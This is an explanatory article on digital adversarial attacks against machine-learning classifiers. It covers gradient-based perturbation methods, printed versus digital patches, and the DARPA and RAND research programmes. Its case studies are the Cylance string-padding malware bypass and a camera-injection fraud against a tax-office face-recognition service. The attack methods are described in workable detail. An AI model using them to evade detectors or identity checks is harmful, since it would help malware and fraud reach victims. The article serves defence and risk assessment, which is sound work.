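# Digital adversarial examples: attacker access to the input signal and insider threats

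## What a digital adversarial example is, and what "hardest" means

A digital adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The attacker changes individual values in the input after it has become data and before the model receives it. The input can be a photograph, a sound recording, a set of financial records or anything else a computer stores as numbers. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows.

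Altering inputs in this way is a form of evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model already in use but not the model itself. Most of the literature, including an open textbook from eCampusOntario, also requires the change to be so small that a person looking at the picture still sees what was there before. In the best-known case, adding a little noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. The computer scientist Bruce Draper recalled this example in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast episode from Open Source Initiative.

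### The standard formulation

Write x for the original input (a list of numbers), y for its correct label and f for the model, and suppose that the model gets this input right, so f(x) = y. The attacker then looks for a second input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed under the threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and knows. Under the definition above, any wrong label counts. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label t and must meet the stricter condition f(x′) = t.

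For images, a common choice is the maximum norm (L∞), which measures only the largest change to any single value. A colour image typically stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, the attacker may raise or lower every one of those numbers by up to 16. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments at or below that limit because people see changes of this size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

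How does the attacker find x′? The simplest method that Kurakin and colleagues tried takes one step. It uses the gradient of the model's cost function J, a measure of how wrong the model is. The gradient gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small nudge would make the model more wrong. The attacker moves every value by the full ε in its bad direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

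They ran this against Inception v3, an image classifier, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Even at the smallest budgets, starting at ε = 2, it halved the share of images whose top label was correct. A slower variant changes each value by only 1 at a time, recomputes the gradient after every step, and keeps every value within ε of the original. At ε = 16, their rule for the number of steps gives 20. When they steered this variant towards the label the model rated least likely, the model misclassified most images at fairly small ε. None of the methods is certain to work on a given image.

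Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change, even when the noise is much larger. The direction of the change matters more than its size. Draper told Federal News Network in a radio interview that the attacker throws "one grain of sand in just the right spot".

The budget is a convention, though, and it excludes some inconspicuous attacks. Kurakin and colleagues compared their work with that of Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition in the same year with printed glasses frames. The frames cover few pixels but change them greatly. A small L∞ budget would exclude them, although a passer-by would notice only odd glasses. A claim that a model resists adversarial examples therefore means little without the norm and the ε.

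### Digital and physical attacks

The formula doesn't specify how x′ reaches the model. According to Kurakin and colleagues, all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed x′ to the model directly. This is a fair assumption for a spam filter or a malware detector, where the attack takes place entirely inside computers. It fits a robot or a surveillance camera less well, because a person in front of a lens cannot set individual pixels.

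Their experiment tested whether the attack needs that control. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, without carefully fixing the angle or distance. They then cropped the photographs and gave them to Inception, which still mislabelled a large fraction of the adversarial images. They also showed clean and altered prints of a washer to a phone app that classified images. The app recognised the clean print but mislabelled the altered ones, which they had made without access to the app's model.

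Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) named the two situations in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. (Google Brain organised the competition for the 2017 NIPS conference and ran all the teams' attacks and defences against each other.) In a digital attack, the adversary has direct access to the data that enters the model and can "choose specific float32 values" (float32 is a standard computer format for numbers). In a physical attack, the adversary can only put objects in front of a camera or make sounds near a microphone. The resulting numbers also depend on the camera angle, the ambient light and the distance to the microphone, so the attacker controls them less precisely.

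In their own example of a digital attack, a spammer alters an image so that a social network's spam detector misclassifies it, then posts it. The attack requires no break-in and no insider. Digital access can simply mean being able to upload a file, although processing between the upload and the model may change the pixel values the spammer chose.

O'Reilly's *Physical-World Attacks*, a book chapter, instead distinguishes digital from physical attacks by the kind of system. Systems that accept uploaded content face digital attacks, and systems that take their input straight from a sensor face physical ones. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when someone alters a surveillance camera's frames after the camera has recorded them. The chapter's definition makes this attack physical because the system reads a sensor, while the 2018 definition makes it digital because the attacker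 sets the values. This is the most important case for insider threats, and the 2018 definition suits it better.

The input path is every stage that data passes through from the sensor or upload to the model, including cables, drivers, networks, storage and preprocessing. Write access is the ability to change data somewhere on that path.

Access to the input is separate from knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals but may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or data who misuses that access, and an outsider with a stolen account has the same technical access. These categories can occur in any combination, but Kurakin and colleagues observed in the competition report that most attacks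 in the literature were white-box and digital.

### Draper's three threats and the GARD programme

The link between digital attacks and insiders comes partly from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February of that year. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures with doubtful relevance to security. The programme was meant to produce a theory of the vulnerabilities, defences against broad classes of attack, and a better way of testing. Draper, a professor at Colorado State University, took over as its manager shortly before the work began.

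He sorted the threats in the radio interview, which the station published as Federal News Network's *What happens if a hacker manages to mess up an artificial intelligence algorithm*. It dates from about 2022: Draper said that GARD had started roughly two years before and had about two years left, and in the 2023 podcast he gave 2024 as the year in which DARPA's funding would end. He named three worries:

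- insiders who can get to the data stream and change the images or other input data
- physical attacks, where someone reaches only the scene and, for example, puts a sticker on a stop sign
- poisoning, where someone reaches the training data during development and plants an error that shows up later

Poisoning happens before the model is in use, so it is not evasion. The other two items are the digital and physical attacks under different names.

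Draper also said that academic projects before GARD had mostly concentrated on the insider scenario, "where someone can play with the exact inputs", and that GARD had extended the work to stickers and poisoning to cover the practical threats. The history supports him on most earlier work, though physical attacks were already known when the programme started. Kurakin and colleagues had printed their images in 2016, and DARPA's own announcement of GARD cited an altered stop sign that a classifier mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

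The interviewer, Tom Temin, first suggested that feeding bad data to a model was in some ways an insider threat, and Draper agreed. But Draper then described write access to the input, whoever holds it. Early work also assumed this access and examined the effects of letting an attacker set the pixels, without specifying that the attacker was an employee. Draper applied the idea beyond cameras too. If a model analyses financial records, he said, the attacker has to get into the database, and after that "it's the same sort of thing".

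GARD produced mainly tools rather than guarantees. In December 2021, DARPA released resources for checking models and defences against known attacks (DARPA, 2021). They include Armory, a test platform for people who evaluate AI systems, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which gives developers standard attacks and defences to try on their own models. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the agency passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024, when it planned to wind the work down, and nothing for fiscal 2025. Draper expected two of the contractors, IBM and Two Six Technologies, to continue work on the software.

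In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, told an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise patterns and physical attacks, but he gave no figures. Draper was more modest in the Open Source Initiative podcast. He did not think any single defence would stay perfect forever, and he said the theory still lagged behind the practice. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key provides, but defenders of machine-learning models had no equivalent.

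### Three meanings of "hardest"

The claim that digital attacks are the hardest kind could mean that they are the hardest to carry out, the most likely to occur, or the hardest to resist once the attacker has the required access. The evidence on these three claims comes from different sources and leads to different conclusions.

"Hardest" can mean most difficult for the attacker. The research organisation RAND concluded that adversarial attacks that hide objects from detection pose less risk to US defence applications than academic work implies. Such attacks demand a lot of knowledge, the routes for delivering them are often infeasible, and cheaper methods that involve no adversarial example often work better. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, similarly found that attacks that need unimpeded access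 to the underlying model are unlikely to be practical against systems with the usual protections. That finding concerns access to the model, not write access to its input. It also leaves room for an attacker to practise on a model that is easier to reach, because an adversarial example made on one model often works on another (researchers call this transfer).

There is little record from which to judge how likely these attacks are. Draper said in about 2022 that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, kept a public list of known attacks on AI systems, that the list was short, and that most entries amounted to mischief. DARPA later started another programme, SABER, to test attacks on military AI systems under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that demonstrations so far had mostly taken place in laboratories, where researchers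 have complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA states on the programme's page that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. That statement is about military systems, and the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that an attack would fail.

A National Academies committee wrote that the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems come through cyber access to their components. This statement is about break-ins in general, so it doesn't support the view that digital adversarial attacks are the most likely. The components it covers include operational data, but also the training data, the model, the software and the output. An intruder who can reach all of these has many options besides computing a gradient, and the committee thought that conventional threats to software and networks frequently dominate the new ones.

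The claim at issue here is the remaining one, about resistance. It concerns how well the model holds up against an attacker who already has write access to the input, compared with one who can only alter the scene. That comparison doesn't depend on how rarely attackers get such access, so the claim and the findings of RAND and the National Academies can both be right. Those findings are relevant to how much an organisation should spend on the problem.

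The ranking of digital attacks as the hardest to resist is an inference from the attacker's greater control; neither Draper nor the National Academies committee makes it. An attacker who sets the input values directly can submit anything a camera could record and much that no camera would. If a digital and a physical attacker have the same budget, a model that withstands the digital attacker must also withstand the physical one, but the reverse does not hold. The equal budget matters because a sticker that changes a small patch beyond recognition may far exceed the ε limit on a digital attacker. Kurakin and colleagues noted in 2018 that models trained to resist small changes everywhere may still fail when someone makes large changes to the background.

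## Why exact control of the input is so hard to defend against

A classifier receives a photograph as tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers, and an attacker with write access can change every one of them. Each change may be too small to matter alone, but the model adds up their effects, and an attacker who knows which way to push each number can make those effects accumulate instead of cancelling out.

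### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Here d is the number of input values, and the weights come from training. Say that the model labels a picture "cat" when this score is above zero. If the attacker adds a change η to the picture, the score moves by w·η. The perturbation budget lets each entry of η lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every product then pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

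ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Scale each value to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Let ε be 4/255, or four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing one value by that much moves the score by only about 0.00016. Changing all of them in the right directions moves it by

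150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

If the model turns its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, the attack raises the probability it assigns to "cat" from about 0.005% (a score of −10) to more than 99.99% (a score of 13.6).

If a coin toss decided whether to add or subtract 4/255 for each value, the changes would be just as large, but most of their effects would cancel. The shift would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 4/255 × √150,528, or about 0.06. The attacker's shift is √150,528 ≈ 388 times that standard deviation. This ratio doesn't depend on ε or on the overall size of the weights. It is somewhat lower when the weights differ in size (about 310 if they follow a bell curve), but it still grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise would need to be hundreds of times stronger to match the attack, and pixel values don't have that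 much range.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. Their ε was 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. To a person, the added pattern looks unrelated to 3s and 7s.

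Defenders have few good options. Smaller weights reduce the shift, but they also reduce the model's response to the features it needs. Training on random noise hardly helps, because random noise almost never lines up with the attacker's perturbation. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of ±ε to a network's training images, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. The defender also needs the model to be right at every point within the budget, because the attacker needs only one wrong answer.

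### From a linear score to a neural network

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, but this ease of training is in tension with resistance to attack. For a small change η, the cost J rises by roughly η·∇ₓJ. The gradient ∇ₓJ takes the place of the weights w, so the best small change is ε · sign(∇ₓJ). This is the one-step attack from the previous section, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single run of backpropagation to compute how J depends on each input value, rather than on each weight as in training.

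On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the attack made one network misclassify 87.15% of the images at ε = 0.1, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A defender therefore cannot rely on low confidence to reveal an attack.

The linear argument shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The strict linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the route between the two images crossed many regions. The fast gradient sign direction also tended to cross more regions than a random direction did. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023),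 a survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, reports that researchers have not agreed on a complete theory. Another possible explanation is that the training data lack some of the features the model needs.

If the gradient changes along the way, it makes sense to take smaller steps and check the direction again, as Kurakin and colleagues did in their slower variant. The general method is called projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) described it as the stronger, multi-step form of the fast gradient sign method. Each step is

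xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is usually much smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any input outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. With the maximum norm, projection clips each value separately. For example, if a pixel value starts at 100 and ε is 4, it must stay between 96 and 104, so if a step takes it to 105, projection moves it back to 104. With a single step of size ε, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

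Neither method is certain to succeed, so a model that withstands both may still be vulnerable to a different attack, and researchers often design new attacks to get past published defences. Both methods need the model's gradient, although an attacker can use the gradient of a substitute model instead and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the target.

The extra steps make the attack much more effective. Kurakin and colleagues compared attacks at ε = 16 on random samples of 102 images. The model classified 36.3% of the images correctly under the one-step attack, but only 1.0% under the iterative attack that steered towards the least likely label.

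### What a printed pattern loses

Those figures assume that the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. Kurakin and colleagues also printed and photographed the same images and measured the destruction rate, their term for the share of successful adversarial images that the model then classified correctly. At ε = 16, the rate was 12.5% for the one-step attack and 72.2% for the least-likely-label attack. At ε = 4, the rate for the least-likely-label attack rose to 90.3%.

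Printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The iterative attack had been almost perfect in digital form, but at ε = 16 the model classified 60.0% of its photographs correctly, compared with 36.4% for the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative method finds subtler combinations of values, which printing and photography then destroy. Their further tests fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. JPEG compression also matters to digital attackers, because someone who uploads a picture before a website compresses it has less exact control than someone who can alter the decompressed values.

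A physical attacker faces several such losses at once. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to test printed patches, lists printing, camera capture, sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a file can specify. A slanted view squeezes the pattern, and distance leaves it with fewer pixels, so fine details merge. The attacker can also usually change only part of the picture. On video, one fixed pattern has to work in every frame, whereas a digital attacker with a fast enough computer can make a new change for each frame.

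The same problem affects sound. In RAND's report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating", with no difference that people could hear, so that a speech-recognition system transcribed it as "continue forward". The attack took about a minute of computing for each second of audio and worked reliably on files, but it failed when the team played the sound into a microphone and transmitted it by radio. That failure is weak evidence, though, because static in the radio test also prevented the system from transcribing unaltered clips. The report also cites another team's speaker-recognition attack, which succeeded 70% to 100% of the time over the air, but cautions that such tests usually put the speaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room.

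### Optimising for many views

Attackers can prepare for these losses by including them in the calculation. The usual technique, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views. Write P for the pattern, t for a random transformation (such as a rotation or a change of brightness), and J(t, P) for a measure of the model's error on the transformed picture. The attacker chooses P to make the average of J(t, P) as large as possible. In practice, a computer repeatedly places the pattern in the picture, applies randomly chosen transformations, and uses the gradients to adjust the pattern. RAND's report describes a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a vision system label it a rifle.

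For a more detailed case, Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a detector that looks at them from above. An object detector finds objects in a picture as well as labelling them, and this one gives each candidate an objectness score, its confidence that something is there. During optimisation the team varied the patch's size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise. They minimised

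max(objectness) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

The first term is the highest objectness score in the picture. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each pixel of the patch to the nearest printable colour. TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns.

This makes printed attacks much more reliable, but the compromise has a price:

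max over P of the average of J(t, P) ≤ the average of (max over P of J(t, P)).

The left side describes an attacker who must choose one pattern for all views, and the right side describes one who may choose a new pattern for each view. With the same patch area and colours, a single pattern can never do better than the tailored ones, and it equals them only if it is the best choice for practically every view. The right side applies to a digital attacker who can alter each frame separately.

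### What write access includes, and what a small budget leaves out

The argument that digital attacks are harder to resist applies to all models, not just linear ones. An attacker with unrestricted write access can send the model any input, including every input that the sensor could produce from some arrangement of the scene. The worst input this attacker can send is therefore at least as bad as the worst input that arranging the scene could produce.

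The argument holds only if the attacker's control of the input is unrestricted. In a system that combines a camera with radar, a solid decoy might affect both sensors, but an attacker who can write only to the camera's data cannot add the radar echo. The argument also compares the best possible attacks, which a real attacker may not find.

Robustness tests, however, hardly ever cover the whole of W. They usually cover a small box around each original image, with sides set by ε, and a printed patch falls outside it. The linear example shows how much this matters. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers only 5% of the image, or 7,500 values. On a mid-grey background the attacker can move each of these by 0.5, nearly 32 times the budget of 4/255. With weights of size 0.01, the score can shift by

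7,500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 37.5,

which is more than the 23.6 that the digital attacker got by changing the entire picture slightly. So robust accuracy at a small ε (the share of inputs a model still gets right under a specified attack within that budget) cannot show how well the model would resist a patch.

Comparing digital and printed attacks is fairer when both use the same patch. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) makes this comparison and concludes that the digital version is harder to defend against, because manufacturing, lighting and distance usually weaken a printed pattern. The paper offers this explanation as general reasoning, not as an experimental result.

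### RAND's drone experiment

RAND tested this difference in the field for its 2022 report. The team drove a Jeep around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In some runs they attached printed patches to the Jeep, and in others they laid patches on the ground along its route. They then ran the video through three detectors. All used the well-known Faster R-CNN design, but each was trained on a different set of aerial or satellite images.

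Zhang and colleagues assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of each detector, though a separate experiment varied that knowledge. They kept the patches printable and made one of them robust to changes in scale. In digital form, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors.

The printed patches did much worse. They could disrupt detection at low altitude, and at 100 feet they made detectors treat the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly, and the patches stopped working. The team estimated from this that hiding something from a distant military sensor could take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

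The difference between digital and printed patches is real, but the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The team inserted the digital patches into the detectors' training images, not into the desert footage, so the setting changed along with the medium. Two of the detectors had also been trained on satellite pictures of towns, and one of these often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The 100-foot limit is specific to this camera, these patches and these detectors, not a general limit on printed attacks.

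RAND also calculated how often a nearly perfect attack would fail on video. If a patch hides the vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector finds it in the other 1%. At 30 frames per second, that is one detection every 3.3 seconds on average, which RAND considered enough for software to track the vehicle. To have an even chance of hiding the vehicle for ten minutes, or 18,000 frames, the patch would have to work in about 99.996% of frames.

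Both calculations treat the frames as independent, as RAND states in a note. Successive frames look much alike, so failures probably come in clusters. The detector might miss the vehicle for 99 seconds and then find it in every frame for one second. The average rate would be the same, but a tracker would have long gaps to bridge. The calculations also apply to any attack with a 99% success rate, including a digital one. But a digital attacker can also make a new change for each frame and, with a copy of the model, check that the change works before sending the frame on.

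### Later comparisons of digital and printed patches

Du and colleagues had already reported more success for printed patches than RAND found. They put patches on cars, or on the ground around them, and filmed a side street and a car park from above. Mean objectness scores fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives the heights as about 40 metres for the street and 60 metres for the car park (roughly 130 and 200 feet), both above RAND's limit. The roof patches were large, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres.

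Woo and Lee ran new digital tests and set them beside the physical measurements from 2021, so their paper adds no new field test. The results for the side street, as reductions in objectness, are:

| Position of patch | Digital, Du and colleagues | Digital, Woo and Lee | Printed, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71% | 73% | 66–80% |
| Around the car | 81% | 86% | 25–57% |

By this measure, the roof patch lost little or no effectiveness when printed. The patch around the car, which was the stronger of the two digitally, lost a great deal. Woo and Lee suggest that this patch must be positioned precisely relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of view disrupt it, whereas the roof patch moves with the car. The advantage of a digital attack over a printed one therefore varies with the attack and can be small.

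The digital and physical averages use slightly different formulas, and the printed patch around the car has only two measurements. A lower objectness score also doesn't always mean that the detector misses the car. The printed tests didn't include a random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut objectness by 29%, so some of the printed roof patch's effect may come from simply covering the roof. The digital ranking also depends on the measure. The roof patch did slightly more damage than the patch around the car by mean average precision, which scores the detector's final results.

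The same problem affects both teams' conclusion that adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the optimisation doesn't improve a patch. The objectness scores support this conclusion, but in Woo and Lee's own results, every type of patch lowered mean average precision more with the weather effects, which means a stronger attack.

Distance also weakened printed patches in a broader test. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 540 phone pictures of 30 kinds of patch at different angles and light levels. The detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres. Stronger light weakened the attacks too.

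However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates for its printed patches, both in front of a camera and in real scenes. Such results are difficult to compare with the others. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical tests are often unsystematic and present isolated successes, which hide how often a patch fails. Its own tests used life-sized cardboard figures, with the patches on a digital screen, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. *AdvScene* instead reconstructs a real scene on a computer, so researchers can keep one patch fixed and change the view around it.

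## Finding where an attacker can alter the input

An attacker needs write access to the input to use any of these digital methods, and some systems make that access much easier to get than others. A website that accepts photographs lets every visitor choose the contents of a file, while a hospital's CT scanner is designed to let almost nobody alter its data. Anyone responsible for a deployed model should therefore start by finding the places where someone could change the data before it reaches the model.

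### How to map the input path

Security engineers call the places where an attacker could get at a system its attack surface. The National Academies committee uses a definition from NIST, the US standards agency: the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The committee starts with the attack surface of ordinary software and adds points that matter because of the AI component, such as the scene in front of a sensor. For evasion attacks, the relevant points are those from which someone can change the input. A simple procedure finds them:

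1. Draw every stage from the sensor or upload to the model, including temporary copies and format conversions.
2. For each stage, list who can change the data there. Include maintenance contractors and software suppliers as well as staff.
3. Note how they could do it, for example with an administrator's password or a device plugged into the network.
4. Note what happens to the data afterwards, both the checks that might reveal a change and the processing that might damage it.

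The table applies these steps to an imaginary warehouse with a networked surveillance camera and a model that detects intruders.

| Stage | Who can change the data | How | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Anyone in view | Clothing, printed patterns, lights | All later processing, and perhaps a guard watching the screen |
| Camera | Installer, manufacturer, anyone with the password | Altered software or settings | Compression, network checks |
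| Network | Anyone who can connect a device to it | Intercepting and replacing the video | Encryption and authentication, if someone has switched them on |
| Recording server | Administrators, support contractors | Editing files or redirecting the stream | Access logs, decompression |
| Preprocessing | Developers and operators | Changing decoded frames in memory or in a shared folder | Often nothing |

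The order of the stages matters because a check can only catch changes made before it. Suppose the recording server verifies that the video came from the camera, then saves the decoded frames in a shared folder for the model. Anyone who can write to that folder can alter the frames after the server has verified the video, so the check will not detect the change.

The answers also depend on who the attacker is. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a risk assessment in which the system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. One question is how easily that attacker can digitally alter the inputs while the model is in service. The answers become numbers between 0 and 1, which the software combines with published success rates to rank possible attacks. The ranking helps the owner compare digital evasion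 with, say, poisoning. But a single number for the whole system doesn't show which stage to fix, so the map is still useful.

### When the attacker submits the file

Spam filters, malware scanners and public model interfaces accept input from anyone, so an attacker can submit an altered input without breaking into the system. The remaining obstacles are the checks and processing that follow.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) documents an attack of this kind on Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. The researchers at Skylight, a security company, switched on the software's detailed logging and found that the software scored programs from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). They then reverse-engineered the software and wrote a small program that called its scoring function, which let them test any file.

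The engine described each file with 7,000 numbers, called features. Three matrix multiplications turned these into 256 values, then another 256, then a single score. Some features, such as the number of sections in the file, were difficult to change without rewriting the program. Many others depended only on which strings of text the file contained, and anyone can add text to a file.

The researchers still had to find strings that the model associated with harmless software. The engine had a separate list of a few dozen program families that could override the main model's decision, and one of them was an online game, which they later revealed was *Rocket League*. They guessed that Cylance had wrongly flagged the game, and that it had then added the game to the list and later retrained the model to accept it. This might have left the model biased towards the game's strings. So they bought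 the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and appended them to Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. This raised Mimikatz's score from −852 to +999.

The researchers cut the addition to 60 KB by keeping only the strings that the model recognised. It worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. They also ran altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them.

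CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives a reported success rate of about 85%, but Cylance's own tests found 50%. The warning adds that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Cylance patched the flaw on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight published it. The company added controls against tampering, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and made the model detect when some features carried too much weight. In September, Skylight reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not verify this.

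The CERT Coordination Center expected that the remaining features would still leave enough room for tampering. It based this expectation on attacks against similar neural networks in face recognition and driving. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

Skylight's attack fits a loose definition of an adversarial example, since the researchers deliberately altered an input to make a model err. It doesn't fit the standard formulation well, and "padding" is a better description, because they set no perturbation budget, computed no gradient, and added 60 KB of text from a game. That text is easy to see in the file, and the attack succeeded because nobody opens the file to look.

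Other accounts of the case contain errors. *Case Studies Page*, an early collection of attacks on machine-learning systems, attributes the bypass to the override list. But Skylight's researchers used the list only as a clue. They had rejected the idea of imitating a listed program because they would have had to match thousands of features. In the Open Source Initiative podcast, Draper described what appears to be the same case as an attack by malware makers in about 2017, but the records from 2019 describe work by security researchers.

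The early collection also contains an attack that does fit the standard formulation. A Microsoft red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, targeted a new product for running AI on local devices. The team queried a publicly available version of the model and built an automated system that kept altering an image until the model got it wrong. People could not notice the changes, and the final image also fooled the product. The entry gives no success rate and links to no fuller report, so it shows only that the attack is possible.

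### When the attacker owns the camera

An attacker may be able to alter the input to a bank's phone app even if the app opens the camera itself instead of accepting uploads, because the person being checked usually owns the phone. Someone with full control of the phone's operating system can feed the app prepared images or video in place of the camera's live output, which is called camera injection.

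Fraudsters used this method against a face-recognition service run by the Shanghai tax authority. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* is a copy of the case's record in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the record, the attackers bought identity details and high-definition photographs of other people on an online black market and registered accounts in their names. They also bought cheap customised phones, modified versions of Android and a "virtual camera" app. Other software turned the photographs into videos with realistic effects such as blinking.

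To capture the user's face, the tax system called the phone's camera interface in the normal way, but the modified operating system returned the prepared video. The attackers passed the check as their victims and used the accounts to send invoices to supposed clients.

Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district described what appears to be the same case at a press conference reported by Yuan (2021). They found the face-recognition fraud while pursuing a very large fake-invoice case. They said the videos showed the victims nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. The group had also helped other people get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and everyday purchases. Those involved faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information.

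AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that two people began the scheme in 2018 and collected $77 million. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the value of the fake invoices at $76.2 million. The figures are close enough that they probably describe the same total. The amount printed on a fake invoice is not the amount the fraudster receives, so $77 million may not be what the two people collected.

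AVID also files the case under "Adversarial Example", although none of these accounts mentions a perturbation. The attackers replaced one video with another. If the face matcher compared the video with the victim's official photograph, it was right to report a match, because the face was the victim's. The system failed to detect that the victim was not in front of the phone.

Liveness checks are meant to detect that. Black Hat's *The Living Dead* (2023), a conference presentation on mobile face recognition, describes the usual sequence. The software finds a clear and correctly positioned face, checks that it belongs to a real person who is present, and compares it with an identity card or an official database. Some liveness checks examine a single image for signs of a printed photograph or a screen. Interactive checks use video and may ask the user to move or read something aloud, or may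 flash coloured light at the face. They are partly meant to stop injected and replayed recordings, but attackers can prepare clips of common movements in advance, as the tax fraudsters did. Attackers who can generate the fake face live can also respond to unpredictable requests.

The World Economic Forum's more recent *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines how attackers use this kind of face-swapping against the remote "know your customer" checks that banks and other firms run to confirm a new customer's identity. It warns that digital checks give attackers more openings, particularly when the process is fully automated or unsupervised.

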